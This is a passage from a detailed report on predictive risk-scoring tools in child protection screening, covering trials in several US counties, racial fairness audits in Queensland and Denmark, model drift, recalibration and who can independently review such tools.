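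The researchers also checked whether the gap had closed because one group got worse decisions, the problem that Jenkins and Tilbury raised. They found that false positives and false negatives fell for both Black and white children. However, they defined errors by later removals, the same outcome the AFST predicts. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped to develop the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's results are in the same direction, which makes the finding more credible.

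A before-and-after design assumes that nothing else affected the two groups differently. Pennsylvania changed its child protection law in 2014, and Allegheny changed other policies around the tool. The second Stanford evaluation also covers the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, while Rittenhouse and colleagues' data end before it. It helps to compare reports that the AFST affects with reports it doesn't, but neglect and abuse reports come from different people about different problems, and their trends could diverge for reasons unrelated to a score.

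None of these studies could establish that children were safer, either. Investigations, case openings and removals are decisions made by the child welfare system, so researchers needed records from outside the system to learn about harm. They also needed to assign the tool at random to rule out other causes.

### The trial in Larimer County

*Better Together?* reports a trial that Grimon and Mills ran in Larimer County, Colorado, from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and screened in about 30 percent of them.

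The researchers randomly assigned whole households, identified by the mother, and kept each household in the same group if it was reported again. Families are often reported repeatedly. If each new report had been randomized separately, many families in the comparison group would eventually have had a score displayed, and the difference between the groups would have been harder to detect.

After someone read out the allegation, a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. It displayed a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years, but only for families in the tool group. The team then discussed the report until everyone agreed. Staff didn't have to use the tool, but they wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

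The researchers then linked the children to hospital records from the whole state, starting 30 days after the family entered the trial. They had named six outcomes in advance:

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
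| Substance abuse or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05, and none of the six is that low. For injuries, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent.

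All six outcomes moved in the right direction, though, and an index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills had not specified in advance how they would combine the outcomes. They tried several other ways and got similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.10. For 11 percent of the children assigned to the tool, staff tried to see a score but the system was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as the comparison group, which is further evidence of a real effect.

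Access to the score probably reduced harm, but one trial isn't enough to estimate precisely by how much. The trial is the best evidence so far that one of these models can protect children.

It is less obvious how the tool had this effect, because teams with the tool did not investigate more families or investigate high-scoring children more often. They did choose different families to investigate. Investigators recorded an injury for about 11 percent of screened-in children in the tool group, compared with 6 percent in the other group. Children whom the teams with the tool screened out also seemed to have fewer hospital visits for harm later, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

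Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what was new. Siblings or custody came up more often in the tool group's discussion notes, by 4.1 percentage points, as did words such as "new" or "prior", by 4.3. The benefit was mostly in complicated reports, such as those with uncertainty recorded in the notes. Their explanation is plausible, but counting words in meeting notes is an indirect way to observe attention. The trial also can't rule out that any reminder to think about family history would have worked as well.

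The results by race need more caution. Without the tool, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, but with it they investigated both at similar rates. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and when the researchers divided them by group and score, the smallest subset may have had as few as 23.

The researchers have also corrected an earlier claim about unequal harm. Previous versions reported a highly significant reduction in gaps between disadvantaged children and others, but that result depended on an error in how a statistical command handled the data. In the February 2026 version, the gaps still look 50 to 80 percent smaller, but the reduction could be due to chance. Allegheny County's 2023 summary predates the correction and still lists the smaller hospital gap in this trial as statistically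 significant.

Grimon and Mills did not detect any effect on removals or new reports. Their trial was so small that it had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15 percent change in removals. They also estimated how the model would have done by itself and concluded that teams using the score would probably do better. They relied on calculations for this comparison because law and practice ruled out letting the model decide for real families.

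Vaithianathan and her colleagues built the tool, and the trial is part of a research programme she leads with Putnam-Hornstein. Grimon and Mills registered the trial publicly before analysing it, which limits anyone's scope to pick convenient results. Still, a second trial by an unconnected team would be very valuable.

### The trials in Northampton and Douglas counties

For *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors got a score alongside the usual case records. Foster placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

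Baron told StateScoop that the tool does not instruct supervisors to remove a child, yet removals of high-scoring children still rose. Those removals may have been what the children needed, but a drop in new reports would be weak evidence of that. Placing a child in foster care can reduce reports about the home even if the child would have been safe there, because the child no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour might report. Hospital records, like those used in Larimer, would be better evidence.

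Showing workers a score can also make the model harder to test later. If the model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and a high score makes removal more likely, some predictions will come true because workers saw them. An agency should keep outcomes from before it displayed scores, or from cases where workers weren't shown a score, and use those to judge accuracy.

Douglas County, Colorado, introduced its tool through a year-long randomised trial that began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman reported in 2025 that staff with access to scores spent about 5 percent less time on each report. These staff were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones.

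This trial could not show whether the scores left children better off. The researchers randomised teams and days, so a family reported twice might have a score the first time and not the second. Grimon and Mills also point out that the pandemic disrupted the trial and that it was too small to detect effects on later outcomes for children. The trial's most useful product may be its recordings of staff at work.

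### What teams said when the score came up

Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 of these meetings, which covered 207 reports. Only some teams had the tool. Those teams were supposed to review the family's history and the new report, discuss them and reach an initial view before opening the score.

When the score matched their view, staff noted the agreement and moved on without questioning the score. They treated scores in the middle as uninformative. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described middling scores as useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score whom courts later removed, which might have helped, but nobody discussed it.

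Scores that contradicted the team got the most attention, though seldom the kind that changes a decision. Staff explained the disagreement in one of three ways:

- The tool relied too much on history. A family with no record would score low however serious the new injury was, and old, already investigated problems would keep another family's score high.
- It gave too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking.
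- It lacked context. In one case, staff thought the score reflected allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight, when the new concern was a step-parent.

Many of these explanations were sensible, and the point about history was correct, since the model did not use the current report. But staff were defending a decision they had already made, and they did not question scores they liked in the same way. A team that always finds a reason why the tool is wrong will sometimes be right, but it will not learn which of its objections are correct.

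Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because it lacked key information. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pressed the others to take the unexplained cuts seriously. In the other, a team saw no need for a new referral after an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open one. After seeing a score of 20, a worker was no longer comfortable with that decision and contacted the colleagues handling the open referral. Both changes look like good practice, regardless of what the investigations found.

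Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and screening decisions, which they took as confirmation that scores rarely made anyone reconsider. The lack of association is weak evidence on its own, because in Larimer a child's score also had almost no relationship to the chance of an investigation, yet access to the tool seems to have changed which children the teams chose.

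The recordings come from one county in the tool's first months, and staff knew researchers would study them. Workers had three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

### Why the counties got different results

The models in these counties are close relatives. The arrangements around them are not:

| County | How staff meet the score | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | The screener reviews the report and runs the tool. A high score makes investigation the default | More high-scoring and fewer low-scoring families investigated |
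| Larimer | The team hears the allegation, sees the score, then discusses the report | Different families investigated, but no more of them |
| Douglas | The team discusses the report, reaches a view, then sees the score | Slightly more high-risk cases investigated, and few minds visibly changed |
| Northampton | The supervisor sees the score with the case records | More placements and services for the highest-scoring children |

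In Douglas County, teams saw the score when they already had an opinion to defend. In Larimer, people saw it early enough for it to affect what they discussed, so it could influence a decision without anyone openly changing their mind. In Allegheny, a high score changed the default decision, which took effect if nobody objected. Timing and defaults would explain most of the differences between the counties' results, but nobody has tested this by randomly varying when people see the score or what the default is. The counties also differ in size, population, staff and the period studied.

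The transcripts and the Douglas trial are easier to reconcile. If scores change about two decisions in every hundred, someone reading transcripts will rarely see a changed decision, and the effect will be hard to detect in a trial. Detecting a rise in the screen-in rate from 30 to 32 percent would take roughly 8,000 reports in each group, so a trial in a single county can run for years without distinguishing a small effect from none.

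Studies of many counties have large samples but less information about how staff use the tools. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) draws on more than a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states. Where agencies adopted predictive models, confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by about 1 percent. The fall was concentrated among lower-risk, Hispanic and Black children, while confirmations rose among high-risk and poorer children. Children were no less likely to have maltreatment confirmed again later, and the effects varied by county.

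*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper that uses national child welfare data from 2010 to 2023, also reports that confirmations fell substantially after agencies adopted screening algorithms. It attributes the fall to hurried staff who default to the algorithm instead of analysing cases themselves. Eiermann argues that fewer confirmations among Black and Hispanic children complicate the claim that these tools expose minorities to more state intervention. Confirmation rates alone can't show which reading is right, because they would fall if investigators stopped confirming weak allegations or if screeners started sending them the wrong families.

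Direct observations give little support to the idea that workers defer wholesale to the score. Allegheny's staff rejected about a third of mandatory labels in the tool's early period, and Douglas County's teams hardly ever deferred to the score. But those studies mostly cover the first year or so of a tool's use, among staff who could do the job without it. They don't show how staff behave after ten years, when nearly everyone at the hotline has always had a score.

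### What an agency should log

An agency can't tell from Larimer's or Allegheny's results how its own staff will respond to a score, so it has to measure that itself. Viewing times and override reasons are not enough, because they don't show what the worker would have decided without the score. The system should therefore record and lock a provisional decision before it displays the score, as Allegheny's system once did with risk ratings, and store it with the final decision.

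Suppose that in one year screeners provisionally screen out 60 reports, then see that these scored 18 to 20 and change 15 of them to investigations. They also provisionally screen in 100 reports that scored 1 to 5, and screen out only two of them after seeing the scores. The tool is then adding investigations and almost never preventing one. The overall screen-in rate would barely show this, though it would matter to an agency that bought the tool to spare families needless visits.

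Staff who give a provisional decision before seeing the score may then defend it, as the Douglas teams did. An agency that wants the score to inform the discussion could ask for provisional decisions on only a random sample of reports. By comparing these with the other reports, it would also learn whether asking for a provisional decision changes the outcome.

The system should keep the exact score, label and input values that the worker saw, and recalculate a sample of scores from the source databases every week. These checks would have quickly exposed the zeros in Allegheny. When a check finds wrong scores, the agency can repeat De-Arteaga and colleagues' comparison to see whether its staff still investigate families whose scores were too low. It should do this separately for staff who worked at the hotline before the tool was introduced and those who joined later, because newer staff are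 the most likely to follow a bad score.

To find out how the score affects decisions, the agency would have to hide it from workers for some households chosen at random, as Larimer did. A hotline that makes 80 decisions a day, investigates 45 percent of reports and hides the score for one household in ten would need about 860 reports without scores to detect a five-point change in the screen-in rate. Collecting them would take about three and a half months. But Allegheny's overall rate stayed flat while the choice of families changed, so the agency needs to compare decisions within each range of scores. If a quarter of reports fall in the highest range, getting the same precision there would take more than a year. It would take longer still because reports about the same household resemble each other.

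During the trial, staff won't see a score for some families the tool would have flagged. They will still have the allegation and the records, as they did before the agency bought the model. The agency can justify the comparison if it doesn't yet know whether the score helps. Before the trial starts, it should decide how often someone will check for serious harm in both groups and what result would end the trial early.

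## Auditing accuracy, unequal errors and change over time

A worker who overrules a bad score protects one family, but the agency also needs to know how often the tool is wrong and for which groups. To find out, it has to compare the tool's past ratings with what happened afterwards. Auditors should choose which outcome to compare the scores with, reconstruct the past scores, count errors for each group and test the cut-offs. They should also check for drift, a change over time in the records, the families or the agency's own practice that makes the tool less accurate. The agency can then decide whether to recalibrate the tool.

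*An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment* (Jenkins and Tilbury, 2024) did much of this for an SDM form in Queensland. Gillingham had found staff treating the form as paperwork, and the state has since withdrawn it. The study covered 17,851 children whom the state investigated after reports in 2018, and checked whether they were investigated again within 12 months, which it calls recurrence. Just over a third of the children were Indigenous. A high rating came with a recommendation to intervene, and a low or moderate one with a recommendation to close the case. Earlier studies of racial fairness in this family of forms had authors with links to the developer.

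### Choosing the outcome

Auditors usually start with the outcome the tool predicts, because the agency already records it. This shows whether the tool works as designed. It may reveal little about harm, and Jenkins and Tilbury did not endorse recurrence as a measure of maltreatment.

Suppose children in two suburbs suffer abuse equally often, but schools and police in one suburb report families twice as often. Caseworkers visit that suburb more and find more to worry about, and courts remove more of its children. A model trained on removals will give those children higher scores, even though they are no more likely to be abused. An auditor who checks the scores against removals will wrongly conclude that they are accurate, since courts did remove more of those children.

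As in Northampton County, how staff respond to a score can also change the outcome. In Queensland, staff opened a case for almost two in five of the children whom the form rated high risk. Services may have prevented some later investigations, and closer contact may have led to others.

The AFST's developers had a partial answer to the proxy problem in their hospital data. The results for each group are more mixed than the overall figures. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that children with high-risk reports were no more likely than others to have that kind of hospital visit afterwards:

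| Reason for hospital visit | Odds ratio, Black children | Odds ratio, other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide-related | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Vaithianathan and colleagues included cancer as a placebo test, because a score that tracks maltreatment should not predict it. Across all children, the link between the score and cancer was weak enough to be chance, but among children who were not Black it was statistically significant and about as strong as the link with abusive injury. That result could still be chance, since cancer is rare, or high-scoring families may have been in worse health or more likely to use this hospital. The score probably carries some information about harm, but less for Black children. An audit should therefore use at least one outcome from outside the agency alongside the one the tool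 predicts.

### Rebuilding the scores

The auditor then recomputes each score from the inputs the system logged that day, using the model version that was running at the time. A mismatch points to a software fault or an undocumented change. But this check would have missed the wrong zeros that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, so the auditor also needs the weekly checks against the source databases.

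Developers' own accuracy figures need checking too. The first AFST had a published AUC of about 77 to 78 percent, which Vaithianathan and colleagues later said was too high. They had put some children in the training records and their siblings in the test records, so they were testing the model partly on families it had been trained on. Testing on later families avoids this problem.

### Errors in Queensland

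The AUC for the AFST's second version was 74.4 percent for Black children and 77.4 percent for other children. That suggests the tool ranked risk slightly better among the other children, but an auditor also needs the false positive and false negative rates for each group.

In Queensland the false positive rate was 48.9 percent for Indigenous children and 31.7 percent for non-Indigenous children. The false negative rate was 39 percent for Indigenous children and 59 percent for non-Indigenous children. Counts per 1,000 children, worked out from Jenkins and Tilbury's figures and rounded, are easier to interpret:

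| Rating and what followed | Indigenous | Non-Indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, investigated again | 171 | 84 |
| High risk, not investigated again (false positive) | 352 | 252 |
| Not high risk, investigated again (false negative) | 109 | 121 |
| Not high risk, not investigated again | 368 | 542 |

The form produced 100 more false alarms per 1,000 children among Indigenous children than among non-Indigenous children. The false negative rates were 20 points apart, but the number of missed children was nearly the same in both groups because fewer non-Indigenous children were investigated again. An agency that looked only at the rates could easily think the gaps in false alarms and missed children were equally large in practice.

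The form was also a weak predictor for everyone. About 29 percent of children with a high rating were investigated again, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Because that difference is so small, the form would make many mistakes wherever the state set the cut-off.

### Why equally reliable ratings can produce unequal errors

The organisation that developed the SDM forms, now called Evident Change, has preferred a different test. Its researchers compared outcomes for children of different races who had the same rating. Among Michigan children rated very high risk, investigators confirmed new maltreatment within a year for 28 percent of African American children and 30 percent of white children, according to a 2005 study that Jenkins and Tilbury cite. The Michigan form looks fair on this test because the two rates are nearly equal.

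Critics start from the children who turned out not to have the outcome, and ask whether those in one group were more likely to get a high rating. A tool can pass the developers' test and fail this one. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 children, a high rating always means a 50 percent chance of another investigation and any other rating means a 10 percent chance:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
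| Investigated again | 280 | 200 |
| Rated high risk | 450 | 250 |
| Rated high risk and investigated again | 225 | 125 |
| Not rated high risk but investigated again | 55 | 75 |
| False positive rate | 225 ÷ 720 = 31% | 125 ÷ 800 = 16% |
| False negative rate | 55 ÷ 280 = 20% | 75 ÷ 200 = 38% |

The ratings are equally reliable in both groups, yet among children who are never investigated again, those in Group A are twice as likely as those in the other group to have been rated high risk. More children in Group A are investigated again, so more of them must be rated high risk for the rating to mean the same thing in both groups. Half of the children rated high risk are never investigated again, so the group with more high-risk ratings also has more false alarms.

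The general rule links four quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of children who have the outcome. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of high ratings that the outcome follows. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The tool correctly rates a share p(1 − FNR) of the group as high, and for each of these children it falsely rates (1 − PPV)/PPV others as high. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group falsely rated high. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of children without the outcome, gives the false positive rate. For Group A, the rate is 0.28/0.72 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.80, or 31 percent.

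If a tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV, the share of flagged cases that are correct) for two groups with different base rates, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The only exceptions are tools that are useless or impossible in practice, such as one that never gives a false alarm. Chouldechova set out this relationship in 2017 when she analysed COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants.

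Comparing outcomes within a risk level is a reasonable way to check whether a rating means the same thing for every child, even when groups have different base rates. Jenkins and Tilbury go too far in arguing that the comparison is valid only if the base rates are equal. But if a developer publishes only this comparison, readers may not see a large gap in false alarms between groups.

The Queensland form failed both tests, in opposite directions. Among children rated high risk, 32.7 percent of Indigenous children were investigated again, compared with 25.0 percent of non-Indigenous children. By the developers' standard, then, the form understated Indigenous children's chances of another investigation. Correcting this would require raising their scores, which would produce more false alarms for Indigenous families.

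The weight an agency gives each test should depend on how far it trusts the outcome it records. Indigenous children in Queensland were about five times as likely as others to be the subject of a report in 2019–20. If heavier surveillance produced some of the extra investigations, matching the scores to them would carry the effects of that surveillance into the form's scores. That risk is a good reason for Queensland to give more weight to the gap in false positives.

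An agency whose outcome comes from hospital records might reasonably decide differently. It can also ask the people affected, as in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). It should publish both tests in any case.

### Where the Queensland gap came from

The form had no question about race, but 21 of its 28 items were more common among Indigenous children, and all 21 were more strongly associated with being Indigenous than with recurrence. Jenkins and Tilbury measured this with Cramer's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The number of earlier investigations had a value of 0.192 for Indigenous status and 0.122 for recurrence. Four items had no association with race, but they didn't help predict recurrence either.

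Indigenous children were investigated again at 1.43 times the rate of other children. After adjusting for all 28 items on the form, the figure was still 1.24, so the items account for less than half of the difference. The data therefore support only part of an argument the developers could make, that the items are more common among Indigenous families because those families face more risk, and the form correctly detects it.

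Queensland told staff to apply a "cultural lens" to the form's results, and they often rejected its advice. This did little to correct the imbalance:

- When the form recommended intervention, staff opened a case for 37.1 percent of Indigenous children and 38.9 percent of others, a difference that could be chance.
- When it recommended closing the case, they opened one anyway for 6.3 percent of Indigenous children and 5.2 percent of others.

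Among children with no later investigation, staff had opened cases for 23.3 percent of Indigenous children and 17.1 percent of others. That gap is much smaller than the one in the form's recommendations, mainly because staff opened far fewer cases than the form recommended. These figures are also a poor measure of staff accuracy, because staff were deciding whether a child needed protection rather than predicting another investigation.

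### Cut-offs and other design choices

An auditor can test a cut-off by counting needless high ratings for each correct one. In Queensland there were about two for Indigenous children and three for non-Indigenous children. The agency then has to say whether that ratio is acceptable, given what a high rating leads to. Three to one might be acceptable if a high rating leads to an offer of childcare, but not if it leads to a court case.

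The average accuracy of all high ratings can make a cut-off look better than it is, so the auditor should also move the cut-off by one point and count how many correct and incorrect high ratings this adds or removes. Suppose lowering it adds 80 high ratings, of which 12 are correct. The average could still look reasonable, even though the change added nearly six needless ratings for each correct one.

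Other decisions by the developers can matter as much as the cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues (2023) examined several of them in *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the AFST for the American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil rights group. They had the model's weights, three months of data from its use in early 2021, and records from 2010 to 2014 much like those the developers had used, so they could retrain the model under different rules.

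The researchers first examined the rule that gives a whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. When each child was scored separately, Black and other families were spread fairly evenly across the scale, except at the two ends. Under the household rule and the county's age limits, 33 percent of Black households were labeled high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Larger families don't explain this, because Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children. The developers had mostly reported accuracy by child, but investigators visit households, so the audit should also count errors by household.

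The ACLU team then looked at disability. The version of the tool they studied used three facts from public behavioural health services, including whether the alleged perpetrator had any record there. Among people whose data differed only in that fact, those with a record scored up to three points higher. Three points can raise a family's score from 15 to 18, where the default is to investigate. A parent who pays for private therapy may have no such record.

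Some of the model's other facts can never change, such as whether anyone in the household has *ever* been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. These still apply to a parent who has stayed out of trouble for twenty years. The jail item applied to 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of others, and the juvenile probation item applied to 27 percent and 9 percent.

Removing these records barely lowered the model's AUC. Retraining it without the "ever in" facts lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Dropping the behavioural health data, or all the disputed records together, lowered it by less than 0.01. The AUC is an average, so an auditor should still check which children cross the cut-off before concluding that the model performs as well without the records.

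Dropping the records, however, would have left most of the racial gap in place. In reports naming five or more people, the model recommended investigating Black households more often than others by 17.4 percentage points with the "ever in" facts and 15.6 points without them. The better argument for dropping the records is that they should not count against a parent forever when they add so little to the prediction.

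The ACLU team asked Allegheny County for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. In 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services defended the AFST in general terms, saying it had narrowed racial gaps in decisions. Both sides could be right, because a score can run higher for Black households while staff who use it treat families more equally than they did before. Even if the gap in investigations has narrowed, whether an old stay in jail should count against a parent is still a policy question.

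### Denmark's Decision Support tool

Researchers in Denmark built Decision Support, a tool that scores reports about children on a scale of 1 to 10. They tried it on 208 cases in the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring between November 2018 and February 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara audited that version in *Failing Our Youngest* (2024). They obtained its weights through a freedom of information request, but privacy rules kept them from seeing the training data, and the developers declined to share the code or the evaluation results.

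The researchers had no data on outcomes and couldn't calculate error rates, so they created profiles of fictional children, changed one fact at a time and checked how the score changed. This method needs no confidential records, so an agency could use it on any tool before release.

Age had a large effect on the score. In the formula, being 17 years older adds about 0.19 to the raw score, roughly as much as a report of physical or sexual abuse. A newborn whose parents were reported for substance abuse scored 6, while a 12-year-old reported for something like skipping school scored 7. Hansen and colleagues also cite a 17-year-old with no reports who scores 8, but this is weaker evidence because the tool was meant to run only after a report.

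In one real case from the trial, worse than any of the invented ones, a social worker rated a two-year-old with suspected neglect at 9 and the tool gave the child a 1. The worker kept the 9. Staff used the tool only after finishing their ordinary work on each case, so no child's treatment depended on it, but they changed their own ratings in 21 percent of cases after seeing its score.

The choice of outcome probably explains much of the age effect. The developers counted a child as maltreated if any of three things happened within 180 days: a placement outside the home, a severe new report or a preventive measure. Severe reports included those about a crime the child had committed. Preventive measures can be as mild as a place in a youth club, though it is unclear whether the developers counted the mild ones. Danish authorities also receive more reports about older children and place more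 of them outside the home. A model trained on these events will tend to give high scores to teenagers and low scores to toddlers who can't tell anyone about abuse.

Hansen and colleagues also found that the developers had standardised the data before separating training records from test records, which lets information leak between them. They expected this to have inflated the reported accuracy. But with about 120,000 reports, standardising on the training records alone would hardly have changed the averages, so this error probably mattered much less than the outcome did.

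Legal doubts had stopped further trials before the audit appeared. According to *Notat om ændringer i projekt Underretninger i fokus* (2022), a note from TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, the research centre behind the project, independent legal experts objected that the tool would look up the same set of facts about every family, whether or not the case called for them. A law firm that advised the project disagreed and saw no need for changes, but the team dropped its plan to test the tool on real cases as a precaution.

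The developers have since changed the outcome the tool predicts and how it handles age. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i fokus* (2023) describes a version that predicts placement within 12 months and compares each child only with others in the same age group. Social workers were to try the tool on fictional cases in a project due to end in late 2024.

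*Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024) reports a model of removals with an AUC above 87 percent. Higher scores were also associated with more crime, illness and school absence. This is a serious attempt to answer the objection that removal is only a proxy for maltreatment, although a teenager's criminal charge is still questionable evidence that someone has maltreated the teenager.

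Danish caseworkers were not using any such model when that study came out in July 2024. Ratner and Schrøder examined all four Danish attempts to build algorithms for child protection and found that none had been fully implemented.

### Drift and recalibration

Allegheny's records changed within about two years of the AFST's launch. The public benefits data no longer matched the data the developers had used to build the model, and health services had redefined their diagnostic categories. Vaithianathan and colleagues removed the benefits data and most of the behavioural health facts from the second version. If these fields had stayed in, the model would have kept producing scores from data whose meaning had changed.

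An agency can catch this sort of drift without waiting for outcomes by checking how scores are distributed. The AFST's twenty bands each held five percent of child entries from 2010 to 2014. If nine percent of this year's child entries score 20, the families, the records or the reporting habits have changed, and the agency should find out which.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, so the agency won't have complete results for a child scored in December 2026 until December 2028. Removals within six months can serve as an early warning, as long as the auditor compares them with six-month figures from when the tool was new.

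To check calibration, the auditor adds up the predicted probabilities and compares the total with what happened. Suppose the predictions for 2,000 children add up to 240 removals and courts removed 168. The model predicted too many. What to do about it depends on the pattern:

- **The shortfall is similar at every score and in every group.** Courts have probably become less willing to remove children. The ranking may still be sound, so the agency can rescale the probabilities and look again at its cut-offs.
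- **High-scoring and low-scoring children have become harder to tell apart.** Some facts have lost their predictive value, and the developers need to re-estimate the weights on newer cases.
- **The error is concentrated in one group.** Re-estimating may help if the old data contained few children from that group. If the same facts predict differently for different groups, a single set of weights can't suit them all.

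Jenkins and Tilbury thought Queensland was in the last position and that new weights and cut-offs could not remove the bias. Their evidence shows that the items leave much of the gap unexplained, but not that each item works differently for Indigenous families. Their conclusion is probably still right, because recalibrating to recurrence would have raised Indigenous children's scores. Separate cut-offs could have equalised the false positive rates, but only by treating two families with identical answers differently because of race.

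A recalibrated tool has to pass the same tests as a new one, and the agency should count how many families would cross a cut-off in each direction. The agency should also avoid recalibrating to outcomes that the old scores helped cause.

### How often to audit

Hansen and colleagues call for constant monitoring, as does Crown Princess Mary Center's *CPH Tech Policy Brief #6*, a 2023 summary of the Danish audit for policymakers. Neither names an interval. A workable schedule depends on how quickly each kind of fault can appear and how soon the agency could see it:

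| Check | How often | What should trigger an early full audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rebuilt from source records | Weekly, on a sample | Any unexplained error that moves a family across a cut-off |
| Share of children at each score, by group | Monthly | A lasting shift in the highest or lowest scores |
| Six-month outcomes, by group | Quarterly | A gap beyond a limit set before launch, two quarters in a row |
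| Full audit of errors, cut-offs and outside outcomes | Yearly, and before each new version | A new records system, a change in the law on reporting or removal, or a sudden rise in overrides |

Yearly error rates will be uncertain for small groups. If courts remove 40 Black children in a county in a year and the tool missed 16 of them, the false negative rate is 40 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 25 to 55 percent. The auditor should combine several years, or several counties that use the same tool, before concluding that a gap has opened or closed. Combining years would hide a recent change, so the auditor should also publish the yearly figures.

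When a child dies after receiving a low score, the agency should reconstruct that score within days and look for other children with similar records and similarly low scores, since some may still be at home and in danger. It shouldn't recalibrate the whole tool based on one case.

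## Independent review and what makes it independent

An agency that audits its own tool also chooses which outcome to measure, how large a gap to tolerate and whether outsiders see the results. New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used predictive models since 2018 and now has six. Its internal audit of the first one found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", according to Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026). The agency attributed this partly to real differences between the groups and partly to "some implicit and systemic biases", but the public has only the agency's word for that explanation. The agency says the models need no public oversight because they only help staff decide which cases to review. The public learned that the first model uses 279 variables only in 2025, through an investigation by The Markup, a news outlet.

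Outside reviewers differ in what they can see, publish and enforce:

| Reviewer | Who pays | Who grants access to data | Who decides on publication | Do the findings bind the agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator the agency hires | The agency | The agency, by contract | The agency, unless the contract says otherwise | No |
| University researchers | Grants, universities, sometimes the agency | The agency, by data agreement | The researchers, within the agreement's terms | No |
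| State auditor | Taxpayers | The law | The auditor | No, though the agency usually replies in public |
| Civil rights agency | Taxpayers | The agency under investigation, under legal pressure | The civil rights agency, which may say nothing | Only through a settlement or court order |
| Court | Taxpayers and the parties | The judge, by order | The judge, though family hearings are often closed | Yes, in that case |
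| Journalists | News organisations and donors | Nobody, so they rely on sources and records requests | Their editors | No |
| Advocacy group | Donors and foundations | The agency, or public records laws | The group | No |

A reviewer's independence depends on who pays for the review, who controls publication, who wrote the questions, whether the reviewer has ties to the people who built the tool, and whether the reviewer saw the records or only the developers' account of them. Payment is the easiest of these to check, but it may not matter most. A hired evaluator with an unconditional right to publish can be more independent than a professor who needs the agency's permission to release a table.

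### The reviews Allegheny County commissioned

Allegheny County invited bids to build its predictive tools in 2014 and received 15 proposals. At the end of 2015, months before hotline staff began using the AFST, the county invited separate bids to evaluate the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that Stanford University received $310,000 for an impact evaluation and Hornby Zeller Associates received $95,424 for a process evaluation. An impact evaluation measures whether a tool changed decisions and outcomes, while a process evaluation examines how the agency introduced the tool and how staff use it. The two contracts made up about a third of the $1.19 million the county spent on the project.

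The contracts were separate, so the developers did not evaluate their own work. Hiring the evaluators early also let Hornby Zeller survey screeners two months after launch, while they could still remember the training.

The county also commissioned an ethics review from two academics, Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, and Tim Dare of the University of Auckland. According to the county, they finished it before the launch in August 2016, though the published version is dated April 2017. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) argued that a tool should be compared with the alternatives. Hotline staff also make mistakes without a model, so a tool's errors count against it only if another method would do less harm.

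They also thought it mattered that the county would score families after somebody had called the hotline. An earlier idea was to score every child at birth, when there would be no specific reason to search a family's records. A call provides a reason and limits how many families the county looks up. They admitted that this argument depends on the assumption that a diligent screener could already have found the same information.

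The reviewers compared the AFST with predictive policing when they considered race. A policing model trained on biased stops sends officers to stop the same young men again. The reviewers thought biased records would do less damage in the AFST, because a high score leads to a visit meant to find out what is happening in the home and to offer help.

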